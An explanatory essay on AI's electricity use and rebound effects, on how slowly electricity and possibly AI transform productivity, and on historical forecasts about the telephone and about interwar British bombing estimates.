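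### Cheaper AI and data-centre electricity

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. But Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote on social media that the Jevons paradox had struck again and that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient. Microsoft sells computing power for AI, so Nadella had a commercial reason to hope for that growth.

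So far Nadella has been right about the direction. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, had already fallen from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The changes below come from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency's summary of its research.

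| Measure | Recent change |
|---|---|
| Energy per AI task | Down at least tenfold a year |
| Active users of major AI providers | Up threefold in a year |
| Revenue of major AI providers | Up fivefold in a year |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | Up 50 per cent in 2025 |
| Electricity use of all data centres | Up 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours |

When a price falls and total spending rises, demand normally has an elasticity above 1. That conclusion is less certain here because the models also became more capable. Some customers were paying for things that no model could do a year earlier, so demand would have grown even at a constant price.

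New kinds of task also explain much of the electricity use. Many users moved from simple text queries to video, long reasoning and agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves), which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy. Without that shift, a tenfold cut in energy per task and a 50 per cent rise in electricity use would imply fifteen times as many queries. Answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use.

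Forecasters seem to expect the rebound to continue. The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, and raised this to 950 in 2026, as *The IEA Weighs in* notes. In November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections will limit growth for some years, no matter how strong demand is.

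Total energy use could fall even if data centres use more electricity. The IEA estimates that known applications of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is about 3 per cent of the energy that the world's consumers use, and almost four times what data centres would use in 2030. But economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent, and cheaper production could have rebound effects, so it is uncertain whether total energy use would rise or fall.

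AI's electricity use is also one of its easier effects to forecast. In the Bocconi University essay on technology's unexpected consequences, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that nobody can yet estimate the size of AI's possible side effects. The rebound effect is of little help in predicting these, though it suggests that there will probably be much more AI to cause them.

It also doesn't show who will gain and who will pay. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment are already benefiting, but the effect on household bills is uncertain. The IEA has found no consistent link between data centres and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Other customers could benefit where the grid has spare capacity and data centres cover their own costs, but households could pay more where utilities have to build new lines and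 substations and spread the cost over everyone. Much therefore depends on how regulators divide the cost.

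## Electricity and the slow spread of general-purpose technologies

Writers on AI compare it with electricity more often than with almost any other technology, and the comparison is mainly about timing. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but output per hour in American factories did not start to rise quickly until about 1920. If AI follows the same course, its largest economic effects are decades away.

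The comparison with electricity began as an argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, which generate electric current.

### From one large motor to many small ones

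In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Belts between floors ran through holes that let fires spread.

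*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers adopted electricity. At first, they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. A professor who visited a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 found a single motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms. The owners could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

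Some manufacturers then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. In the early 1890s General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working, and factories with this system typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. That saved little money, because fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs.

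The big gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without shafts overhead, they could place machines in the order they were used, so materials moved straight through the building. Cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere. Roofs no longer had to support the shafting, so builders could make them lighter and add skylights. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

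In 1895 one engineer predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and by 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machines. But unit drive did not become the usual arrangement until the 1920s.

Cost was one obstacle to unit drive, which needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Many small factories could not get electricity until the utilities expanded. Manufacturers were also reluctant to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread most easily in new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven shafts until 1962.

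Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found similar obstacles in records of individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories that switched became more productive than those that did not, so late adopters were forgoing productivity gains.

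### Productivity before and after 1920

The table shows how much factory power came from electric motors at the end of each decade, and how productivity changed during the decade. The productivity changes come from the indexes that Devine prints.

| Decade | Electric share of factory power at the end | Change in output per hour of work | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | Under 5% | +15% | −10% |
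| 1899–1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour was growing no faster than in the 1890s. Over the next ten years, factories increased output by 64 per cent while using 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives one reason why capital productivity fell before it rose. Manufacturers who installed group drive, in which one electric motor ran several machines, paid for motors as well as shafts and belts, without reorganising the work. They could save capital only once they had unit drive, with a motor for each machine, and a redesigned factory.

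David adds that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes 50 per cent. For example, suppose that redesigned factories need half as much labour as old ones for the same output, and that their share of output, s, follows an S-shaped curve, growing in proportion to s(1 − s) and therefore fastest at 50 per cent. Average labour per unit of output is then 1 − s/2, so productivity growth is proportional to s(1 − s)/(2 − s), which peaks when s is about 59 per cent. The peak comes after 50 per cent because each further switch saves the same amount of labour out of a shrinking total.

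It is uncertain how much of the surge came from electricity. Damron cites two studies that credit it with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929, after allowing for changes in labour and capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also connects the surge with the new electric factories. Other economic historians find a much weaker link between electricity use and productivity. Employers had other reasons to save labour in the 1920s, because wages had risen during the First World War and Congress then restricted immigration. Electricity made the new factories possible, but it probably doesn't fully explain why so many manufacturers built them in the same decade.

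### The productivity J-curve

Even firms that adapt quickly can look unproductive at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, a firm has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and adapt its software. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this, but mostly do not count the result as output, because the firm does not sell it.

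Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. It assigns ten of them to work out how to use a new technology. Measured output falls to $9 million, and measured output per employee falls by 10 per cent, although the ten are creating something valuable. Two years later all 100 are back at their old jobs, the new methods work, and output is $12 million. Measured output per employee is now 20 per cent higher than at the start. Part of that gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment, so productivity now seems to be growing faster than it really is. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

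Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied this reasoning to computers and software. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent higher than the official measure.

David had described similar problems with computers. Firms spend heavily on experiments, some of which lead nowhere. Many of the early benefits are improvements in service, such as booking a flight by telephone at any hour, that do not appear in output figures.

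However, the J-curve alone is not enough to predict a boom. For some years, a firm whose experiments will fail shows the same dip in its figures as one that will succeed.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the history of electricity to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through a long series of human decisions. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will come "over decades."

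Their argument divides progress into stages, which the blog post *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The early stages depend on feedback from the later ones, because developers learn what a product lacks when people use it for real work.

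Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of not replacing it. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the bottleneck, because earlier software has already sped up much of the same work.

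They warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

### How AI differs from electricity

To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed wires, motors and a power station within reach. AI reaches people over existing networks, on computers and phones they already own, and most customers pay a small subscription rather than a large upfront sum. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore argues that AI is better compared to search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, than to electricity.

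Narayanan and Kapoor reply that instant access removes only one of several delays and probably makes diffusion slightly faster. The effect may be larger than that, because Damron's evidence suggests that distance from a power plant and lack of money were serious obstacles, and AI largely avoids both. But Devine's history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because manufacturers who already had electricity still took decades to redesign their factories.

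AI may also be able to do some of the adapting, which electric motors could not. Utilities sent people to help factories adapt to electricity. In 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them for free. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. If AI can take over most of what those engineers do, adaptation could become much cheaper and faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, has already written about 90 per cent of its own code.

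Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hardest obstacles to overcome lie outside the technology. An AI system can draft a new plan for running a hospital, for instance, but the staff, insurers and regulators still have to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions adapt slowly, but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. The essay argues that earlier technologies helped people carry out their ideas, while AI can also do the thinking, so it may not belong in the same reference class as electricity. This difference matters more for the distant future than for the next ten years. As long as AI has to work through existing organisations, their slowness will delay its effects, whatever kind of technology it is.

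New organisations could avoid the delay. Unit drive spread through new factories more easily than old ones, and a company that starts with AI has no old routines to replace. The speed of change may therefore depend on how quickly such companies can take customers from established ones. That should be easier in software than in medicine or law, where newcomers need licences.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

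AI has reached firms much faster than electricity did. The Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of American firms were using AI by March 2026, a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT. Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but electricity supplied only 11 per cent of their power by 1904. These measures differ, because a firm counts as a user of AI even if it uses very little. Gallup's finding that 13 per cent of workers use AI daily is a better guide to how much work has changed.

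Neither figure measures how many firms have reorganised around AI, and reorganisation mattered most with electricity. Nobody collected figures on unit drive either, so Devine had to use engineering debates and textbooks to infer when it became common.

Software is the best place to look for early results, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most other workers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

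| Measure | Level with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

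Suppose that code (C) and human review (R) matter equally at one stage of production, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³) to the power of −⅓. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. If AI could also do the reviewing, R would rise too and this limit would disappear. Much of the disagreement about AI's speed is therefore about whether AI will soon be able to do the parts of the job that still depend on people.

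These results can support either side. Most programmers seem to have added a new tool to an old process, as the first factories did with electric motors. But 30 per cent more releases within four years is a considerable gain, similar to what Crocker's manufacturers reported. The newer agents that work alongside developers also raised releases by 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for autocomplete.

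Part of the measured effect could come from developers adopting AI just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues guard against this by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI. Among other studies of coding agents, one randomised trial in 2025 found that the agents made experienced developers 19 per cent slower, while two other studies found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

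The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The study excludes software that companies write for themselves, where some of the largest gains could be.

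AI's clearest effect on the whole economy so far comes from building data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That probably overstates what the data centres added, because a server bought from Taiwan raises American investment but also counts as an import, which GDP excludes.

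AI also supports growth through the stock market. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that soaring share prices make investors richer, so they spend more.

Neither the construction nor the extra spending shows what customers achieve with AI. Building power stations also added to GDP in 1905, long before most manufacturers had learned to use the power well. If AI follows a similarly long delay, heavy investment should come before large gains in productivity, but the figures would look the same at this point if the investment were a mistake. The IMF (2026) leaves open whether the boom is a bubble or the start of lasting growth.

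### What the comparison can and cannot forecast

If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, its economic gains should arrive later than its widespread use and be largest where people redesign their work instead of adding AI to old routines. The software results so far fit both predictions.

The length of the delay is much harder to predict. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) cites, steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. That delay of about sixty years compares with about forty for electricity. The delay for computers depends on the starting date. It was about twenty-five years if counted from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the faster growth of the late 1990s, and extending the resulting trend toward shorter delays would put AI's main gains in the 2030s. But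 the trend disappears if the count starts with the ENIAC of 1945, which makes the delay fifty years.

David warned against this kind of extrapolation. He had noticed that computers were spreading through American business at almost exactly the same rate as electric motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914, about 26 per cent a year, but he thought the similarity was probably a coincidence. In his view, the history of the dynamo showed only that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, not that a surge was guaranteed.

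A long average delay also offers little reassurance about effects that need few users. Productivity statistics cover millions of workplaces, so they change only when many firms do. But a single group could misuse AI to make a biological weapon, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers the most concrete catastrophic risk. Similarly, an AI company only has to reorganise itself to speed up its research with its own models.

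Many of electricity's largest effects on daily life happened outside the factory, and the history of motors and shafts does not help predict them. Some household uses were easy to imagine. The Chicago World's Fair displayed an electric kitchen in 1893, although only about 10 per cent of American farms had electricity even in 1930. The effects of appliances on family life were harder to predict. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances did not free housewives from long hours of work, partly because of another rebound effect, in which families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes.

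Air conditioning involved a longer chain of events. In 1902 the engineer Willis Carrier designed a system to control the humidity in a Brooklyn printing works, where damp air made the paper swell. Cooling ordinary homes required small, cheap motors and a safe refrigerant, which Midgley's CFCs later provided. After the Second World War, air conditioning, along with highways, irrigation and military spending, helped make the hottest parts of the United States attractive to live in. Arizona had about 123,000 people in 1900 and more than seven million in 2020. An engineer in 1904 could describe the factory of the 1920s fairly well, but had no evidence for predicting this migration.

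Narayanan and Kapoor accept the same limit for AI. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about electricity or computers. They therefore prefer policies that do not depend on detailed predictions. They forecast that AI will take decades to change society, but they do not claim to know what people will eventually build with it.

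## What people predicted about the telephone and about bombing

Many people predicted how the telephone would change society, and in the 1920s and 1930s British officials estimated in detail what bombers would do to their cities. Researchers later compared both sets of forecasts with events. Some of the telephone's promoters predicted its future well, in a few cases decades ahead. The British government's estimate of deaths from bombing in the first sixty days of a war was about ten times the number of British bombing deaths in the whole of the Second World War.

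### Pool's study of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected forecasts about the telephone made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War. He sorted the forecasts by subject and asked which had come true and why, a method called retrospective technology assessment.

*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) followed Pool's approach to study 244 predictions about the Internet. It reports that most of the telephone forecasts Pool studied concerned when people would be able to get a telephone, what they would use it for, what side effects it would have, how it would work with other technologies, and whether it would serve social goals. Few forecasters analysed the market, but Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who considered the market and the engineering together.

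In March 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company. Most telephones then worked in pairs, joining, say, a factory to its owner's house. Bell pointed out that cities already had networks of gas and water pipes, and proposed running telephone wires to homes, shops and factories in a similar way, with a central office to connect any two of them. He expected that wires would later join the central offices of different cities. Callers could telephone between New York and Chicago by 1892 and between New York and San Francisco by 1915.

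This plan made commercial as well as technical sense. Ten telephones joined through an exchange allow 45 pairs of people to talk, and a hundred allow 4,950, so each new customer makes the service more useful to the others. In 1885 the managers of Bell's company founded the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) to build long-distance lines. Its founding certificate mentioned connections with "the rest of the known world", more than forty years before the first commercial call across the Atlantic.

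Late in 1876, William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, misjudged the market for the telephone and refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* says he made the worst decision in American business history, but according to IEEE Spectrum (1976), the refusal "wasn't so ridiculous after all". Early telephones were faint and worked only over short distances, while Western Union made its money from messages between cities. But Orton judged the telephone only by what it could do at the time, and Western Union entered the telephone business about a year later.

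William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, did think about the market. Scientific American quotes his remark that Americans needed the telephone but that Britain had "plenty of messenger boys". The remark had some basis, though writers usually tell it as a joke at his expense. Messengers were cheap in Britain, and in 1914 Americans still had more than five times as many telephones per person as the British. Preece's employer was partly responsible for that gap, because the Post Office had restricted telephone companies to protect its telegraphs.

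### Telephone forecasts that failed or pointed both ways

Some journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime. People could call the police quickly, but criminals could use telephones too, and illegal bookmakers came to depend on them. Pool noted that neither the telephone's developers nor experts on policing had predicted that it would defeat crime. He was disappointed by historians and social scientists, who had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects.

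Experts still made mistakes when they forecast outside their own subject. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, hoped that a world telephone system would push people towards a common language and join them in one brotherhood. He argued much more convincingly that skyscrapers depended on telephones, because without them messengers would have to carry every message in and out, and the lifts they needed would leave too little room for offices. Carty knew enough to reason about lifts and floor space, but he had no comparable basis for predicting that telephones would bring brotherhood.

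The skyscraper argument implied that telephones would make cities denser. In *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells expected them to help spread cities out, because a businessman could bargain from his library at home. Pool concluded that the telephone had done both. A manufacturer who once had to work beside his factory could move his office downtown, near bankers and customers, and leave the factory on cheaper land at the edge of the city. Families could move to the suburbs and still reach shops, doctors and friends.

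Both forecasts were right about the mechanism, but a city planner could not have used either one to work out whether the centre would gain or lose people overall. The planner would also have had to estimate the size of each effect and add the effects of streetcars, cars and lifts. Pool found many other pairs of opposing effects. For example, a telephone lets a head office supervise its branches closely, but it also lets managers work far from the head office.

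The accuracy of forecasts of the telephone's growth depended heavily on how far ahead they looked. In 1926 Arthur Pounds expected growth to continue, and he was wrong about the next ten years but right about the next fifty. He reported that telephone use had not shrunk in any of its first fifty years. The United States had more than 17 million telephones, one for every seven people, and he saw "no saturation point in sight". But the number fell by about a sixth between 1930 and 1933, during the Depression, and a million fewer farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920. After the Second World War, almost every American household got one.

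Pool's finding about who forecast well needs some caution, because the successful forecasters often controlled what they were forecasting. Bell's company could build the exchanges Bell had described, whereas a reformer who predicted less crime could not make it happen. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), a study of American predictions, found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Both findings could be true, since an engineer may understand telephones well without knowing who will pay for them.

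### The bombing war that Britain expected

According to Blackett's *Studies of War, Nuclear and Conventional* (1962), writers were predicting devastating air attacks on cities by 1912. German airships and aeroplanes killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War (*Air raid casualties in the First World War*, 2015). Afterwards, officials had to estimate how much worse the next war would be so they could plan hospitals, shelters and burials.

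*The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of the war, explains that the casualty forecasts came from multiplying the weight of bombs an enemy might drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. The Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, supplied both numbers. Its estimates of the weight of attack rose steeply.

| Date of estimate | Bombs expected, tons a day |
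|---|---|
| 1922 | 75, for an indefinite period |
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 |
| 1937 | 644, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day |
| 1939 | 700, for the first fortnight |

The worst German raid of the First World War had dropped only about three tons on London. The Air Staff reached its figure of 644 tons by assuming that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, which could together carry 2,250 tons a day. It assumed that a third of the bombers would attack France, and made further deductions for British defences, bad weather and accidents.

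In 1924 the Air Staff decided to assume fifty casualties for every ton of bombs, a third of them deaths. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, used an estimate of 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured over sixty days. At fifty casualties a ton, that many casualties would require an average of 600 tons of bombs a day.

Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* describes how other departments worked out the effects of the predicted bombing. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass graves because coffins would have used 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

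### Where the figure of fifty came from

The multiplier came from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff believed the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which gives 52 casualties a ton. The official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the figure to about 45.

Even that figure depended on a few unusual events. Two raids caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties, and a single disaster at a printing works killed 38 people and injured 85. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130 casualties, and a rush to a shelter caused 28. Without the shells and the rush, the rate falls to about 38 a ton. (Anti-aircraft guns would fire in the next war too, so officials had some reason to count their shells.)

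The Air Staff also had a lower figure of 16 casualties a ton for First World War raids across the whole country, where many bombs fell outside crowded cities. Its higher figure, 121 a ton for the two daylight raids on London, was partly the result of a clerical error. The Air Staff counted 532 injured instead of 432, which matches the toll of the daylight raid of 13 June 1917.

A constant multiplier was a mistake in any case, because if bombs killed people, sent others to hospital and drove many more out of London, fewer would be left for later bombs to hit. But fifty was easy to remember, and officials kept using it as the tonnage estimates rose. By 1937 most senior officials in the civilian departments did not know where the figure had come from.

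According to the first reports, 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona in March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, caused 3,000 casualties, so the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties a ton. About six months later, it received data on almost all the bombing of Barcelona during the war, which gave only 17.2 casualties a ton. This lower figure turned out to be almost exactly right for British cities, but Titmuss could not establish from the files whether every department had seen it or how seriously anyone took it.

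### What happened between 1939 and 1945

Germany did not begin its mass attack on London until September 1940, a year after the war started. The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 62,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
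| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

Titmuss blames the exaggerated prediction of deaths mainly on the assumed casualty rate per ton of bombs. He is right about the war as a whole. About 71,000 tons fell on Britain, roughly twice the tonnage that the sixty-day estimate implies, but killed about a tenth as many people as predicted.

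During the main bombing of London, from September 1940 to May 1941, an average of about 30 tons of bombs fell each day. The forecast of 700 tons a day was more than twenty times too high, a larger error than in the forecast of casualties per ton, which was about three times too high. Together, the two errors made the expected daily casualties about seventy times too high.

### Why the estimates were wrong

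The Air Ministry expected the Germans to bomb very accurately. By 1939 it thought that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet might drop 40 tons of bombs into a square a quarter of a mile wide. But defenders shot down many bombers in daylight raids, and bombers at night often could not find their targets. British crews had the same trouble over Germany. A 1941 study of their photographs found that only about a third of the aircraft reported to have attacked a target had come within five miles of it.

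Night bombing explains only a little of the error in the Air Staff's figure of fifty casualties per ton. Daylight raids caused about 50 per cent more casualties per ton than night raids, but the Air Staff had based its figure on night raids. Shelters, evacuation and the poor quality of the original data probably explain more.

The forecasters also overrated the German air force. They had assumed that its bombers would fly from Germany, but the bombers that attacked London had much closer bases in occupied France and the Low Countries, which should have made a heavy attack easier. But Germany had designed its air force largely to support armies, and it had few heavy bombers. It also kept losing aircraft and trained crews. A force that loses 5 per cent of its aircraft on each raid, without replacing them, is down to about half its strength after fourteen raids.

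Predictions about morale were even further off. In 1924 a government committee thought the most likely cause of chaos would be the "moral collapse" of workers in vital services. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant 3 to 4 million mental casualties in six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds they expected to flee London.

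Instead, officials had to coax people to leave. Only 45 per cent of the expected number joined the first official evacuation, and psychiatrists found their consulting rooms empty when the bombing began, according to The Spectator (1950). Here too, better evidence had been available. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that severe anxiety and hysteria had been very rare there during the civil war.

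Officials underestimated the problem of homelessness. Bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed, and by June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at least temporarily. Bombs damaged more houses per ton than anyone had expected, and the authorities were unprepared. The precautions also had some smaller effects. For example, about 130 children drowned in water tanks that towns had set up for fighting fires.

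### Erdil's argument and Patel's reply

In April 2025 Ege Erdil used these forecasts to argue against making detailed plans for AI, because he expects new information to make such plans obsolete. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Britain had suffered fewer casualties from bombing in six years than its government had expected in three weeks. The official figures support him. At the forecast rate of 700 tons of bombs a day and fifty casualties a ton, Britain would have reached its actual total for the war, about 295,000 killed and injured, in less than nine days.

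Erdil gave practical reasons for the error, including the difficulty of bombing by day, poor accuracy at night, and the success of firefighters. He also thought planners had underestimated the cost to the attacker. By his account, the Allies at first spent four or five dollars on aircraft, fuel and training for every dollar of damage they did in Germany.

Patel objected that bombing did become as terrible as people had feared. American firebombs killed 84,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, and Allied bombers destroyed large parts of many German cities. Patel added that the Americans had to pass over about a dozen cities when choosing targets for the atomic bomb because firebombing had already ruined them. Erdil replied that this destruction took years, whereas the British had expected it within weeks, and estimated the gap at a factor of about a hundred.

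Erdil's figure fits the pace of the destruction but not the total. Airminded's *Repost* (2008), by a historian of British fears of bombing, finds that the predicted attack would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the real one, but only about 10 times as destructive overall.

Patel's example is stronger than he made it sound. The worst day British officials imagined for London involved 3,500 tons of bombs, which would kill 84,000 people at the Home Office's rate of 24 deaths a ton. The Tokyo raid killed as many with about 1,700 tons. It dropped incendiary bombs on a weakly defended city of crowded wooden houses, conditions that London did not share. The forecasts badly overestimated what Germany could do to Britain in 1939, but within six years bombers could kill as many people in a city as officials had feared.

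By the end of the war, bombing had killed around 600,000 civilians across Europe, according to Overy. British officials had expected the same number of deaths in Britain within two months.

### What the forecasts did for civil defence

Despite their errors, the forecasts gave the government reason to prepare. It moved mothers and children out of the cities, distributed shelters and trained rescue workers. Evacuation helped even over short distances. Outer London boroughs such as Hampstead and Wandsworth had about a third as many casualties per person as central ones. The forecasts were partly self-defeating in Merton's sense, because people acted on them and fewer died as a result.

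It is hard to say how many lives these preparations saved. They could reduce the number of deaths per ton of bombs but not the tonnage Germany dropped, and overestimating the tonnage contributed more to the error in the expected pace of casualties. Evacuation and shelter would have been useful whether bombs killed 60,000 people or 600,000.

Measures that depended on more specific predictions did worse. By the end of 1937 the government had made 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks, but nobody dropped gas on Britain, though the masks may have helped deter a gas attack. Fear of bombing also affected foreign policy. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. An exaggerated forecast may therefore have saved lives by encouraging civil defence while making the government more willing to give way to Germany.

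### Why some forecasts were better

Telephone companies could correct their forecasts because they saw every month how many customers had joined and what they would pay. British officials had no large raids on their own cities to learn from between 1918 and 1940, so an error made in 1924 could go uncorrected for sixteen years. Good evidence did come from Barcelona, but it seems to have changed little.

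The two groups also had different reasons for making forecasts. A telephone company that greatly overestimated demand would lose money. An official who predicted too few casualties might leave wounded people without hospital beds, so it was sensible to prepare for more than seemed likely. But other departments then treated these worst cases as the expected result. To estimate property damage, a committee chose the First World War figure of £35,000 a ton, from the war's most destructive twelve months, over the £14,250 a ton for the whole war. It then multiplied the higher figure by a tonnage that was already pessimistic.

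A better method was to test each part of the estimate separately. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new experiments on bombs to forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. According to a later government publication, the real raid exactly confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came, with half the bombs the scientists had assumed. If the damage matched, they had underestimated the effect of each bomb by about half. That was still closer than the Air Staff's casualty rate, but Bernal and Garwood also overlooked the homeless.

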